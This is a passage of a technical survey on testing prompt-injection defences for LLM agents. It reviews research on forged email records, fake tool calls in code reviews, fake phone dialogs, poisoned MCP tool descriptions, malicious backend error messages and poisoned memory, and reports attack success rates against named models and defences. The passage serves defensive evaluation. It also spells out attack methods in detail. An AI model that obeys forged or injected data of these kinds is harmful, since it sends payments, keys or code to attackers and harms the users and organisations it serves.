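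Most of the remaining attack success rates are below 10%. The highest is 23%, on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents. That attack used fixed templates with imitated delimiters, and a search that started from those templates would succeed at least as often.

The GCG results are weak evidence that LocalAlign is strong. Plain GCG succeeded only 26.92% of the time against the undefended model, while fixed templates reached 89.42%, so a low rate for plain GCG means little. The version with imitated delimiters did much better on the undefended model, but it succeeded against Meta SecAlign in only 2.40% of cases. Chen and colleagues applied Meta SecAlign to the same base model and broke it 89.1% of the time with genetic search, though on a different benchmark. A low success rate for the imitated-delimiter version therefore can't show that LocalAlign is strong either.

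#### Heads of Security

Shilov and colleagues trained RL-Hammer attackers against several models and tried each attacker on all of them. The best attacker succeeded 10% of the time against the gated GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 85% against SecAlign. On Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 1% and 82%.

The most successful attacker against the gates was trained on SecAlign. The attacker trained on the gated GPT-OSS-20B itself succeeded only 3% of the time, probably because it seldom received a reward. During training, it succeeded in 3.2% of its attempts, compared with 80.2% for the SecAlign attacker. The 10% may therefore partly reflect an attacker that had too few successes to learn from.

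The researchers also ran a white-box attack called Claudini, which searches for a 120-token suffix for each case. Before the search, a language model revised the attack over 50 rounds to work better against the gates. Claudini needed about three times as much computation to pass 50% success against the gated model as against the undefended model or SecAlign. On AgentDojo, this took about $6\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations. A modern data-centre GPU can perform around $10^{15}$ per second, so the search would take ten minutes at a tenth of that speed. The gates increase the computation the attack needs, but someone who has the model's weights can still easily run it.

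This is to be expected from the formula for the gates. A gate of 0.1 reduces attention to untrusted text but doesn't remove it. If an attacker finds text that draws 91% of a head's attention before gating, that text still gets half afterwards.

The gates preserved most ordinary abilities better than the alternatives did. Meta SecAlign's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 92.2% to 2.0% when the prompt included one worked example, often because the model answered the example instead of the question. With the gates, accuracy on the same prompts was 93.2%, close to the undefended model's 93.7%. ASIDE, as Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, almost lost the ability to call tools, so a low attack success rate would not have shown that it resisted attacks.

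But the gates reduced Llama's utility from 33.7% to 18.3% on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must change their plans in response to what they read. They also made GPT-OSS-20B flag fewer attacks. When Shilov and colleagues asked it to summarise emails and flag injections, it flagged 3.11% of the injections with the gates and 11.03% without. This matters if a company wants the invoice assistant to warn the accounts department about a suspicious email.

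#### SecOPD and SecPO

Peng and colleagues designed SecOPD for answers that are partly right. The invoice assistant might summarise an email correctly and then add a sentence that the attacker asked for. DPO can only label a whole answer good or bad, whereas SecOPD scores each token. The model writes an answer to the attacked input $x_a$, and the original model, given the clean input $x_c$, rates the same tokens. Token $z_t$ receives the score

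$$A_t=\log\pi_0(z_t\mid x_c,z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x_a,z_{<t}),$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Words that make sense only because of the injection are unlikely given the clean input, so they get a low score and become rarer.

PISmith, which Peng and colleagues called the strongest adaptive attack in their evaluation, succeeded 9.0% of the time on SEP against their defence, compared with 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. On AgentDojo, they used only fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against their defence and 5.5% against Meta SecAlign. The defended model's average utility across seven benchmarks was the same as the undefended model's.

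When Chen and colleagues retested the SecOPD recipe, PISmith still succeeded 9.0% of the time, but genetic search with 800 attempts succeeded 86.7%. Both attacks had succeeded almost every time against the undefended model, so trying them on that model first would not have shown that PISmith was the wrong test for this defence. Testers therefore need at least two attacks that work differently.

SecPO changes SecAlign's loss, which measures progress relative to the original model's behaviour on the *attacked* input and so tends to hold the new model close to one that follows injected instructions. An ideal model would answer an attacked input $x$ exactly as the original model answers the clean version $x_c$. Developers have both the original model and the clean input during training, so they can compute the ideal model's probabilities and replace $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ with $\pi_0(y\mid x_c)$ in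 both fractions of the loss. For any one example, this changes the size of the training step but not its direction. The step becomes larger for examples in which the injection strongly influenced the original model.

Chen and colleagues combined this with adversarial training. For each example, a search tries 240 times to find an injection that works on the current version of the model, and the model then trains on the best one. This took 18 hours on 16 GPUs for Llama-3.1-8B, and they reused the injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Under genetic search on SEP, the attack success rate against Qwen fell from 93.7% with Meta SecAlign to 60.9% with the stronger training examples, and to 13.3% when they also changed the loss.

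The SecPO test is the most thorough in the table. It used three automated attacks that the model hadn't been trained against: genetic search, a tree search and PISmith. The genetic search reimplements the one from Nasr and colleagues, and is probably faithful because one of SecPO's designers built the original. None of the attacks succeeded more than 13.3% of the time on SEP. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

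On AgentDojo, attacks still succeeded in 7 of 80 cases, or about 9% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 17%). An attacker who could choose among a dozen such tasks might expect to find one that works. Half of the successful attacks cost \$13.20 or less to find, which is very little if the reward is a fraudulent payment.

Chen and colleagues also ran 1,838 fixed attacks from another benchmark, DTaP, which places injections in many positions and channels. They present this as an answer to Jia and colleagues, who had called for more varied injected prompts and locations. The attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 45.9% against Meta SecAlign.

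Many of the attacks that still worked on both benchmarks presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, according to the instructions in a software project, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an extra file with weak encryption code. The agent did this and also completed the user's repair. The user's task still succeeded in 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. The new training made this trick, which also defeated prompt sandwiching, work much less often but did not eliminate it.

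Chen and colleagues expect future attackers to rely more on false information. A false bug report, for instance, could lead a coding agent to install the attacker's package without instructing it to. SecPO and the other trained defences in the table use training examples in which the untrusted text contains an instruction. Such examples are unlikely to teach a model to doubt an email that merely gives the wrong account number.

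## Testing whether system-supplied data can be forged

The invoice assistant pays only known suppliers, so a stranger who emails it an account number should get nothing unless the model mistakes his email for a supplier's. In the attack that Choi and colleagues call *agent data injection*, the attacker writes text in a field he controls, such as the body of an email, and the model treats part of it as a value the system supplied, such as the sender's address.

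### A second email from the supplier

The mail tool returns each message as a record. The mail service fills in the identifier and sender, while the email's author writes the subject and body. The thief sends one email from his own address. Partway through, the body imitates the end of one record and the start of another. The fake second record lists the supplier's address as the sender and contains an invoice with the thief's account number.

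The mail tool correctly returns one record, with the thief's address in the sender field and all of his text in the body. But in the model's token stream, a second email seems to begin partway through that text, so the model processes the record as two emails from different people. It ignores the stranger's email, calls the payment function with the amount and account number from the supplier's invoice, and reports to the user that it has paid the supplier.

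The model has followed the user's request throughout, and anyone who checked its reasoning would find a sensible decision based on false information. The payment would go through if the design relied on the model to check who sent the invoice, but would fail if program code compared the account number with the supplier file.

The thief hasn't changed any trusted input, since the real sender field still contains his own address. The defence fails because the text below that field affects how the model reads it.

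### The two formal statements

Choi and colleagues write a call to the model as $\mathrm{LLM}(I,D)$, where $I$ is the instructions and $D$ is the data the agent has gathered. They divide the data into a trusted part $D_T$, which the tools or the agent generate by their own logic, and an untrusted part $D_U$, which outsiders can influence. $D_T$ includes the field names and the values of the identifier and sender fields. The attacker embeds text $D_A$ in the untrusted part, which becomes $D_U\Vert D_A$.

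Instruction injection succeeds if the model produces almost the same output as it would if the attacker's text were among the instructions:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,D_U\Vert D_A))\approx\mathrm{LLM}(I\Vert D_A,(D_T,D_U)).$$

Agent data injection succeeds if the output is almost the same as it would be if the text were among the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T,D_U\Vert D_A))\approx\mathrm{LLM}(I,(D_T\Vert D_A,D_U)).$$

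The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker delivers his text the same way in both cases. Training a model to keep instructions apart from data can prevent the first result but has no effect on the second, in which the attacker's text stays within the data.

The second formula also suggests a control test. For the invoice assistant, the tester can have the mail service return two real records, the second sent from the supplier's address and containing the thief's account number. If the assistant still doesn't pay, something other than the sender is stopping the payment, so a failed forgery is weak evidence that the model can recognise one.

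### Why escaping does not help

Programs use a standard method called *escaping* to stop text from imitating structure. In JSON, a common format for tool results, quotation marks show where each text value begins and ends. If an email contains a quotation mark, the mail tool puts a backslash before it to mark it as part of the text. A parser follows this rule every time, so an attacker can forge structure only by getting exactly the right characters in the right place, which escaping prevents.

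A language model has only learned what records usually look like, so it may mistake an escaped quotation mark for a real one. Choi and colleagues found that this happens often. They asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google simple questions about tool results, such as who sent an email or how many events a calendar contained. When the forged text contained escaped quotation marks, the models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks. The range was 33.3% to 100% for summaries of web pages. These were easier to attack because web agents generally don't escape the markers in them, so the attacker could use real ones.

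Forged data doesn't have to match the real format closely. On GPT-5.2, the attack on JSON worked 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks and 38.8% of the time with dollar signs instead. It mattered more whether the forged record was complete. Attacks that used stray fields rather than a whole record succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time across the six models.

Since so many characters work in the attack, a filter has to remove them all. When Choi and colleagues stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields, attack success fell to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web pages. But web addresses and file paths contain the same characters, and accuracy on ordinary questions about web pages fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

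### Attacks on agents in use

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on several products. Web agents receive a summary of each page in which every button has a number, and the agent's program keeps a table that links the numbers to the buttons on the page. An attacker can post a product review containing a fake summary entry for a harmless button, with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. If the agent clicks the fake button to read more reviews, the program looks up its number and buys the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, which all number the buttons in order, so the attacker can predict the number. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random identifiers.

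The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were vulnerable to two attacks. In the first, the user asked for a fix recommended by a project's maintainer, and a stranger had posted a comment that included a forged maintainer comment containing a malicious command. In the second, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looked good. The description of the change included a fake tool call that appeared to fetch the code and return a harmless result. The agent mistook this for code it had already seen, and merged a malicious change without reading it.

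The second forgery is more powerful, because an attacker who can invent a tool call can invent any value a tool might return. It is also harder to prepare. The attacker can see the format of a comment by running the agent himself, but he can't see the markers around tool calls, because the vendor's servers add them. Choi and colleagues had to get the models to reveal those markers, which doesn't always work. They used the same method to attack ChatGPT and Claude while the models were connected to email, and both named the forged sender when asked who had written a message.

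OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but do not measure how often they would succeed against the current versions.

### Which defences reduced the attacks

Choi and colleagues added 108 data injection attacks to AgentDojo and measured how often they succeeded against an agent using GPT-5.2, with and without defences.

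| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for injected commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes its plan before reading untrusted data | 40.7% |
| Random field names | The program adds an unpredictable suffix to each name | 28.7% |
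| CaMeL, no policy | A model that cannot call tools reads the untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | The program also tracks where each value came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Code checks each tool call against a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | The program also tracks what influenced each decision | 0% |

The 935 instruction injections already in their version of AgentDojo succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in any of these set-ups, and 0.2% without an added defence. This contrast probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because the instruction injections were old and fixed, and developers have had time to train models against them. Searches for new attacks have broken many defences that resisted fixed ones, so these results don't establish that GPT-5.2 resists instruction injection in general.

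Defences that look for commands or for departures from the user's task did almost nothing to stop data injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the data injections. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 data injections and referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one of those referrals. Planning in advance didn't help much, since the forged data fits the plan.

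The helpful defences limited what the agent could do with a value. Progent stopped an attack only when its policy covered the forged argument, such as the recipient of a payment. CaMeL's tracking should have done better in its normal mode, but CaMeL lost a value's labels when a model extracted the value from a tool result. Choi and colleagues reported this as a bug to CaMeL's developers.

None of the 108 attacks succeeded against CaMeL in strict mode, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. Some attacks may have failed because the agent stopped before it reached the forged data. The tester should check each failed attack to see whether a label blocked the harmful action or the agent had already stopped. Even if labels blocked all 108, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of attacks of this kind would extend to about 3.4%, and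 an attack designed for CaMeL might succeed more often.

### When nobody forges a field

A model that read every record correctly could still act on false data. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) described data injection attacks without any forged structure in their earlier paper, *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*. In what they call an unsafe data flow, a user asks an agent to email a summary of the news, and a false article can end up in the message. In an unsafe control flow, the user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and an attacker's guide can determine which commands the agent runs. In both cases, the agent correctly identifies the text as coming from the web but still uses it because the user asked it to.

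Better field separation wouldn't prevent either attack. Kim and colleagues instead kept untrusted text away from the model with access to sensitive tools, passed it along as a reference, and warned the user before the text could influence a privileged action. A tester should therefore try both a forged record and a plain false statement. If they work equally often, the attack's success doesn't depend on the forgery.

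An attacker can also set a real field to a misleading value. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone changed his display name on Discord, a chat service, to the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where he had already been talking to the agent, it checked his user ID, which he couldn't change, and refused. He then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There, the agent accepted the name and began preparing to shut down the system.

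Discord reported the new display name accurately, so the mistake was treating the name as proof of identity. The paper suggests putting the owner's user ID in the agent's permanent instructions. The result also shows why testers should repeat a failed impersonation in a new session, where the agent may have lost the context that made it suspicious.

### Fake dialogs on phones

Agents that operate a phone often work from screenshots, which don't record where each piece of text came from. An app can draw a box that looks like a message from the operating system, and the agent has to judge from the box's appearance who sent it.

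In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such *in-app fake dialogs* with an automated attacker called MobileProbe. They assume the user has installed an altered copy of an ordinary app, such as an unofficial ad-free version. The app can show any dialog inside its own window without special permissions. These dialogs usually contain instructions for the agent, so they combine instruction injection with a false claim about who is giving the instructions.

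MobileProbe first runs the agent on the task without an attack and picks a page where the agent is about to make an important decision. It then searches for a dialog that works by rating and rewriting its attempts, with up to 15 evaluations per task. A filter discards out-of-place dialogs before the agent sees them. Jin and colleagues compared MobileProbe with fixed dialogs from an earlier benchmark, running each of 39 tasks three times.

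| Agent | Fixed dialogs | MobileProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model for screen positions | 5.1% | 95.7% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5, a small open model | 27.4% | 92.3% |

The fixed dialogs made the first two agents look almost safe. Their low rates also indicate that these agents don't press "Accept" on everything. However, the test counts any press of "Accept" as a successful attack, even though the attacker might need further steps to achieve their goal. The rates therefore measure how easily a dialog fools the agent better than they measure the resulting harm.

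One problem with fixed attacks is that an agent may never encounter them. When a security expert chose where to place the attack, agents did not encounter it in 12.0% to 22.9% of tasks, depending on the agent. When MobileProbe chose the placement, the range was 3.6% to 6.0%. Testers should record whether the forged content reached the agent, and should not count a run as a successful defence if it didn't.

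Jin and colleagues didn't test any defences. As one possible defence, the program could tell the agent which app drew each window, since the operating system has that information. This would expose a shopping app that imitated a system message, but not one that made false claims under its own name.

### Envelopes written by the framework

A framework can add a *metadata envelope* to each message, which is a block of text identifying the sender and channel. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes its use for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents' instructions tell them to trust only the envelope for information about the sender and to ignore anything similar in the message. Maiti presents this as the answer to the display-name attack.

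The envelope can correct the agent's information, but the model still has to tell a real envelope from an imitation in the message below it. Maiti calls the envelopes "cryptographically structured", but a signature protects the agent only if program code checks it, since a model can't verify one by reading it. He calls this layer the "most brittle" of his four defences because it depends on the model following instructions, and he reports no adaptive test of it.

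Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested forged envelopes in messages between agents. The messages asked the receiving agent to install a program that would send out sensitive files. Han varied how strongly a label warned that the message was untrusted, and in some runs added a line that made the message appear to come from the agent's own user. He counted a *semantic breach* whenever the model did not clearly refuse.

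With a genuine envelope, strong labels reduced the breach rate by 56 to 61 percentage points compared with no label, and weak labels reduced it by about a quarter to a half as much. The forged line reduced the benefit of the strong label, with an interaction odds ratio of 2.10. If a strong label cut the odds of a breach to a tenth with a genuine envelope, it would cut them to about a fifth with a forged one. The effect of forgery also differed between the programs that ran the agents, and stored memories of earlier successes or failures mattered more than any change to the labels. Han used one forged line throughout, so a search for better ones could well reduce the strong label's benefit further.

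An agent resists a forged label better if it can check the claim against another source. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) placed false warnings in documents to stop agents from doing legitimate work. An attacker could similarly email the invoice assistant a fake notice that the supplier's payments are on hold. Xiao's defence tags each piece of content with a trust level and requires the agent to check a warning against official records before it stops.

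With accurate tags, three models wrongly stopped in 0, 4 and 0 of 15 document tasks. When Xiao forged the tags, they wrongly stopped in 0, 3 and 1. When he changed the official record so that the task was no longer approved, they correctly stopped in 14 or 15. The models evidently relied more on the record than on the tags. However, the samples are small, and in a second set of 16 tasks, forged tags raised one model's needless stops from 4 to 6. Xiao also used fixed warnings and did not run a search to adapt them to the models' responses.

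Telling a model to be more careful can make it more vulnerable to forged data. When Xiao did this without the tags and checks, the false warnings stopped Gemini 3 Flash in 86.3% of 51 tasks, up from 9.8%. Its performance on the same tasks without a warning didn't change, so a test without attacks would have missed the problem.

### Random markers

The program can make the real markers unpredictable instead of relying on the model to recognise an imitation. It adds a *nonce*, a random string used for a limited time, to the field names or to the markers around untrusted text. A thief who writes his email in advance doesn't know the string, so he can't copy it.

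*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) analyses a simple version in which the program picks a separator at random from a list. The attacker knows the list and guesses. A correct guess defeats the defence, and a wrong one occasionally works too. If the list has $n$ separators and a wrong guess works with probability $q$, an attempt succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)q.$$

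With 100 separators and $q=2\%$, each email has about a 3% chance of working, and a thief who sends 50 independent emails has a 78% chance that at least one works. A longer list reduces only the chance of guessing the right separator, so the success rate can't fall below $q$. The list's designers can measure $q$ with fixed attacks, but an adaptive attacker would try to raise it by finding text that works with the wrong separator.

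An attacker might also learn the string. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) considers an attacker who extracts a separator from one response and reuses it later. Its remedy is to generate a new separator for every request. This might not stop a hostile website that the agent visits twice during one request, because the site could learn the separator on the first visit and use it on the second.

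Choi and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker has the right string. They replaced the button numbers on web pages with random identifiers, as ChatGPT Atlas does.

| Model | Numbers in order | Random, attacker doesn't know | Random, attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% | 0% | 93.3% |
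| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |

The defence works completely as long as the identifier stays secret. If it leaks, the attack succeeds more often than it did without the defence on all four models where its success rate had been below 100%. A model may treat a hard-to-guess identifier as evidence that an entry is real. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attacks, and the individual differences are uncertain.

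On JSON, random suffixes kept attack success at or below 3.0% even when the attacker knew them. In these tests, the program also told the model to trust only fields with the right suffix, which may have made it read the structure more carefully in general. Running the same prompt without the suffixes would show how much of the benefit comes from the prompt.

Random suffixes worked less well in the full agent test, where 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. Most of the successful attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a payment in a bank statement the agent was totalling. The item lacked the right suffix, but the agent still counted it. If a user asks the invoice assistant for the total owed to suppliers this month, a forged invoice could change the answer in the same way.

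These tests cover an attacker who knows the defence, and even one who knows the secret, but not one who keeps adjusting the text. The learned delimiters in *LTBD* resisted forged copies in fixed attacks, but they were not tested against such an attacker either. They also separate only the instruction from the data, so they do not distinguish a sender field from the email body below it.

### Checking the original fields in code

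Program code can check the record that the tool returned instead of interpreting the text that the model saw. *Causality Laundering* compares two such checks on a contact whose name is trusted but whose email address came from outside. The simpler check tests only whether an address has appeared in an earlier tool result, and it allowed the agent to send mail there. The other looks up the label on the address field itself, and it blocked the message. This was one scripted case, not a search for ways around the check.

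For the invoice assistant, code could require the model to name the message that contains the invoice, then look up that message's real sender. An invented message would have no entry in the mail service's records. But if the thief can learn or predict the identifier of a genuine email from the supplier, he could give his forged email the same one. The lookup would then find the supplier's address, and the code would allow the payment. In the attack on web agents, the program likewise correctly looked up a number that the model had taken from a false entry.

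The code should therefore also check that the account number and amount appear in the original message with that identifier. Similarly, before a coding agent's program merges a change, it can check its own log to confirm that it really fetched the code. A forged tool call in a description does not appear in that log.

The original field may also be false, because a sender can in principle put any address in an email's "From" field, as *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) points out. A system called DMARC lets mail servers reject such forgeries, but not every domain uses it effectively. Code that trusts the sender field should therefore also require proof that the email passed authentication, and the tester should send one email that fails authentication.

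Some evidence suggests that code checks can withstand an adaptive attacker, though it comes from a different problem, preventing models from leaking secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to attack nine defence configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Comparing an account number with the supplier file is a similarly simple check. Finding the right message and confirming its sender involves more steps, and an adaptive test should attack each of them.

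## Testing the channels that the design treats as trusted

An attacker who can't forge the mail service's records may still reach the invoice assistant through a channel other than email. The assistant also reads tool descriptions, error messages, its own stored notes, messages from other agents and whatever the user pastes, and it acts on the user's approval. Designers often trust these channels because they belong to the system or to a known partner. Testing only emails and web pages doesn't show whether that trust is justified.

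### Error messages from another team's software

Software companies often divide an application between teams, so one team might run the backend, the server that stores the data, while another writes the part that users see. If the second team uses a coding agent, the agent calls the backend, reads any error it returns and tries to fix the problem. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls the backend and writes an error message that presents a harmful action on the second team's machine as the fix.

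The backend's team is entitled to report errors in its own service. It has no authority over the other team's files, passwords or settings, but it effectively gains that authority when the agent follows the message. The invoice assistant would face the same problem if a supplier's web portal displayed a message saying that the assistant had to submit the mailbox password to see the invoice.

Fu and colleagues built the same to-do list application in four programming languages and asked an agent to repair a failing test. The backend behaved normally until the agent made a particular request, then returned the malicious error. The ten attacks included sending out a login key, installing an unknown package and repeating a pointless repair 100 times. An attack counted only if the agent completed the action, so a stolen key had to reach the researchers' server. They tested five models, running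 15 trials for each combination of model, language and attack, for a total of 3,000. The attack succeeded in 2,845 trials (94.8%). The programming language made almost no difference. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%).

In a separate test on the Python version, the attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, and 58.7% against Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both products could run commands without asking a human. In the simpler research agent from the main experiment, the same attacks had succeeded 84.7% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 98.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

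The products blocked three of the ten attacks almost completely, and the messages in those three contained explicit commands or sensitive file names. When Fu and colleagues described the same actions in more general terms, the three attacks succeeded between 33.3% and 73.3% of the time. Substituting these results would raise the average success rates to about 75% for Codex and 71% for Claude Code. The reported averages probably understate how often an attacker who rewords the messages even once would succeed.

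### The same text in three places

Fu and colleagues also tested whether it matters where the agent finds the malicious text. For three of the attacks, they put identical text in a debugging document, a log about the current failure, or the backend's reply to the agent's own request. The agent's task required reading the relevant document or log, so the text reached the model in every trial. Each figure comes from 45 trials.

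| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Static document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Reply to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Testing only the document would have made both models look fairly safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would also have looked safer than GPT-5.4-mini, by a small margin (one successful attack against four), although it did worse in the other two channels. A low attack success rate in one channel is therefore weak evidence about the others, even when the attacker's goal and wording stay the same.

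The experiment doesn't show that documents are safe. The text was written as an error message about a failure that the agent had supposedly just caused. That makes sense in a reply from the backend but seems out of place in a document. An attacker who could only edit documents would write text that fits in a document. The tester should therefore run a separate search for each channel and report each result. An average would hide the differences between channels, since the mean of GPT-5.4-mini's three rates is 46%, which doesn't match the rate for any of them.

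A compromised service can also change its replies during the attack. In another experiment, the backend chose each message based on what the agent had already done, asking first for details of the machine, then for details of its network, and finally for a credential. All three models tested completed all three steps in each of 15 trials. When the backend kept demanding retries, successful attacks used about 2,000 times as many tokens as the normal task. Testers should run a live service that fails on purpose and lets the attacker write each reply, because a test that plants one message in advance would miss both attacks.

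### Tool descriptions

Many agents connect to outside tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard under which each tool server sends the agent descriptions of its tools. A description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool, so an attacker only has to publish a server that somebody installs.

Makers of agent frameworks generally assume that the user has already decided to trust the server. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, reported the problem to four organisations, and all four declined responsibility for fixing it. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. LangChain replied that its library should pass on the server's information unchanged.

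Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 fixed attacks on 18 models, using eleven frameworks and a direct connection to the model. A malicious server ran alongside a legitimate one, and the agent's files contained a fake secret. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a result. A success usually meant the agent had made a call containing the attacker's address or had read the planted file. The researchers confirmed that the secret reached their server in only 255 of the 2,113 successes, partly because many malicious tools recorded the call without sending anything.

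None of the frameworks checked the descriptions, and in nine of the twelve set-ups the attack success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%. The choice of model mattered far more, with rates from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. The attacks used published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that newer models may have been trained on them. An attacker who searched for new techniques might succeed considerably more often against the models that look safest.

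Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed these poisoned tools in 14.5% of runs, compared with 95.8% for the malicious error messages in the main CARI experiment. The attackers' goals and texts differed too, so the channel doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the 14.5% figure alone would have greatly overstated the model's general resistance.

Products that use MCP also vary in how well they resist poisoned descriptions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested four kinds of poisoned description on seven products and found attack success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. Four kinds of attack are too few to establish that a product is safe.

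A tester should install their own tool and search for a description that successfully attacks the system under test. They should also try attacks in the parameter descriptions, because the model receives those too. They should then test changing the tool's description after the user has approved it, since an attacker can publish a harmless version first.

### Tools that compete to be chosen

A hostile tool can also put its text in the results it returns, provided the agent calls it. In *A2M* ("attraction-to-manipulation"), Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the problem of getting the agent to call the tool from that of manipulating it through the result. If the agent calls the tool with probability $s$, and the result then leads it to the attacker's goal with probability $m$, the attack succeeds with probability $sm$. A tester who measures only $sm$ can't tell whether attacks failed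 because the agent resisted the tool's result or because it used another tool.

To raise $s$, the attacker uses a language model to write names and descriptions that present the tool as official, urgent, comprehensive, efficient or secure. The attacker runs the agent three times with each candidate and keeps the candidates that the agent calls. To raise $m$, one model reads the record of each failed run and explains what went wrong, and another rewrites the tool. This is the same attack loop that Nasr and colleagues describe, applied to a tool instead of an email. It cost about \$3 for each task and goal.

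Li and colleagues ran their test on 95 tasks from a benchmark with 527 MCP tools. The agent using GLM-4.6 called the malicious tool in 93.6% of cases on average. They repeated the test with restrictions modelled on FIDES, Microsoft's labelling system. These restrictions treat results from third-party tools as untrusted and sensitive local files as confidential, and check each later tool call against a policy.

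| Attacker's goal | Without restrictions | With restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Waste tokens | 32.4 times the normal cost | 9.0 times the normal cost |
| Steal a key | 65.9% | 20.6% |
| Add a server to the agent's settings | 64.3% | 22.9% |
| Make the user's task fail | 92.9% | 11.1% |

The agent still called the malicious tool in 74% to 86% of tasks, so most of the protection came after the call. The restrictions helped, but Li and colleagues don't report searching for new attacks against the restricted agent. They also don't report how many ordinary tasks it could still complete, so some attacks may have failed because the agent was less able to do anything. If the policy had covered every path, a key labelled confidential could not have reached an outside tool. The 20.6% of attacks that still succeeded may therefore have involved unlabelled keys or calls that the checks missed. A tester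 should trace each success to find out which.

The attack was much weaker on models it hadn't been fitted to. On four other models, the agent called the malicious tool 63.6% of the time on average, and the last three goals in the table succeeded 24.5% of the time. GPT-5 called the tool in about two-thirds to three-quarters of tasks but never revealed the key or changed its settings. The results for GLM-4.6 also assume that the attacker knows the user's task in advance. This assumption may matter less than it seems, because names and descriptions fitted to ten tasks still led the five models to choose the tool in 74% to 90% of cases on 50 similar tasks.

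### Stored memory

Many agents save notes in one session and retrieve them in another. A design may trust these notes because the agent wrote them, although their contents can come from an attacker. Suppose the invoice assistant reads an attacker's email saying that a supplier has changed banks, and makes a note of it. When the user asks it to pay that supplier a month later, the email is no longer in the model's context, so a defence that looks for hostile text in tool results finds nothing.

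A test that ends with the first session can't show whether hostile text saved in an agent's memory affects later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, adds one hostile text to a tool result in the first session, lets the agent finish and save its notes, and then gives it further tasks. It covers five memory systems that store notes in different forms, and records separately whether the text entered memory, whether the agent later retrieved it, and whether it affected a later task.

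These steps need separate measurements because an attack that rarely works in any one session can still become likely over time. Let $w$ be the probability that the agent saves the false note, $r$ the probability that it retrieves the note in a later session, and $a$ the probability that it then acts on it. If the later sessions are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ goes wrong is

$$w\left[1-(1-ra)^n\right].$$

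With $w=0.5$, $r=0.3$ and $a=0.6$, the attack has a 9% chance of working in one later session but a 49% chance of working at least once over 20. The attacker sends only one email in either case. Sessions are unlikely to be fully independent, so running a long series of them is better than relying on the formula.

*MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, found that poisoned memory stays effective across different models, memory systems and types of attack. Defences that check a note when the agent saves it were much weaker against attacks more complicated than a directly corrupted note, such as attacks built from several parts and notes that do nothing until a particular situation arises. A tester should therefore include notes that look harmless individually. For the invoice assistant, one note could say that a supplier has merged with another company, and a second could give that company's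 bank account.

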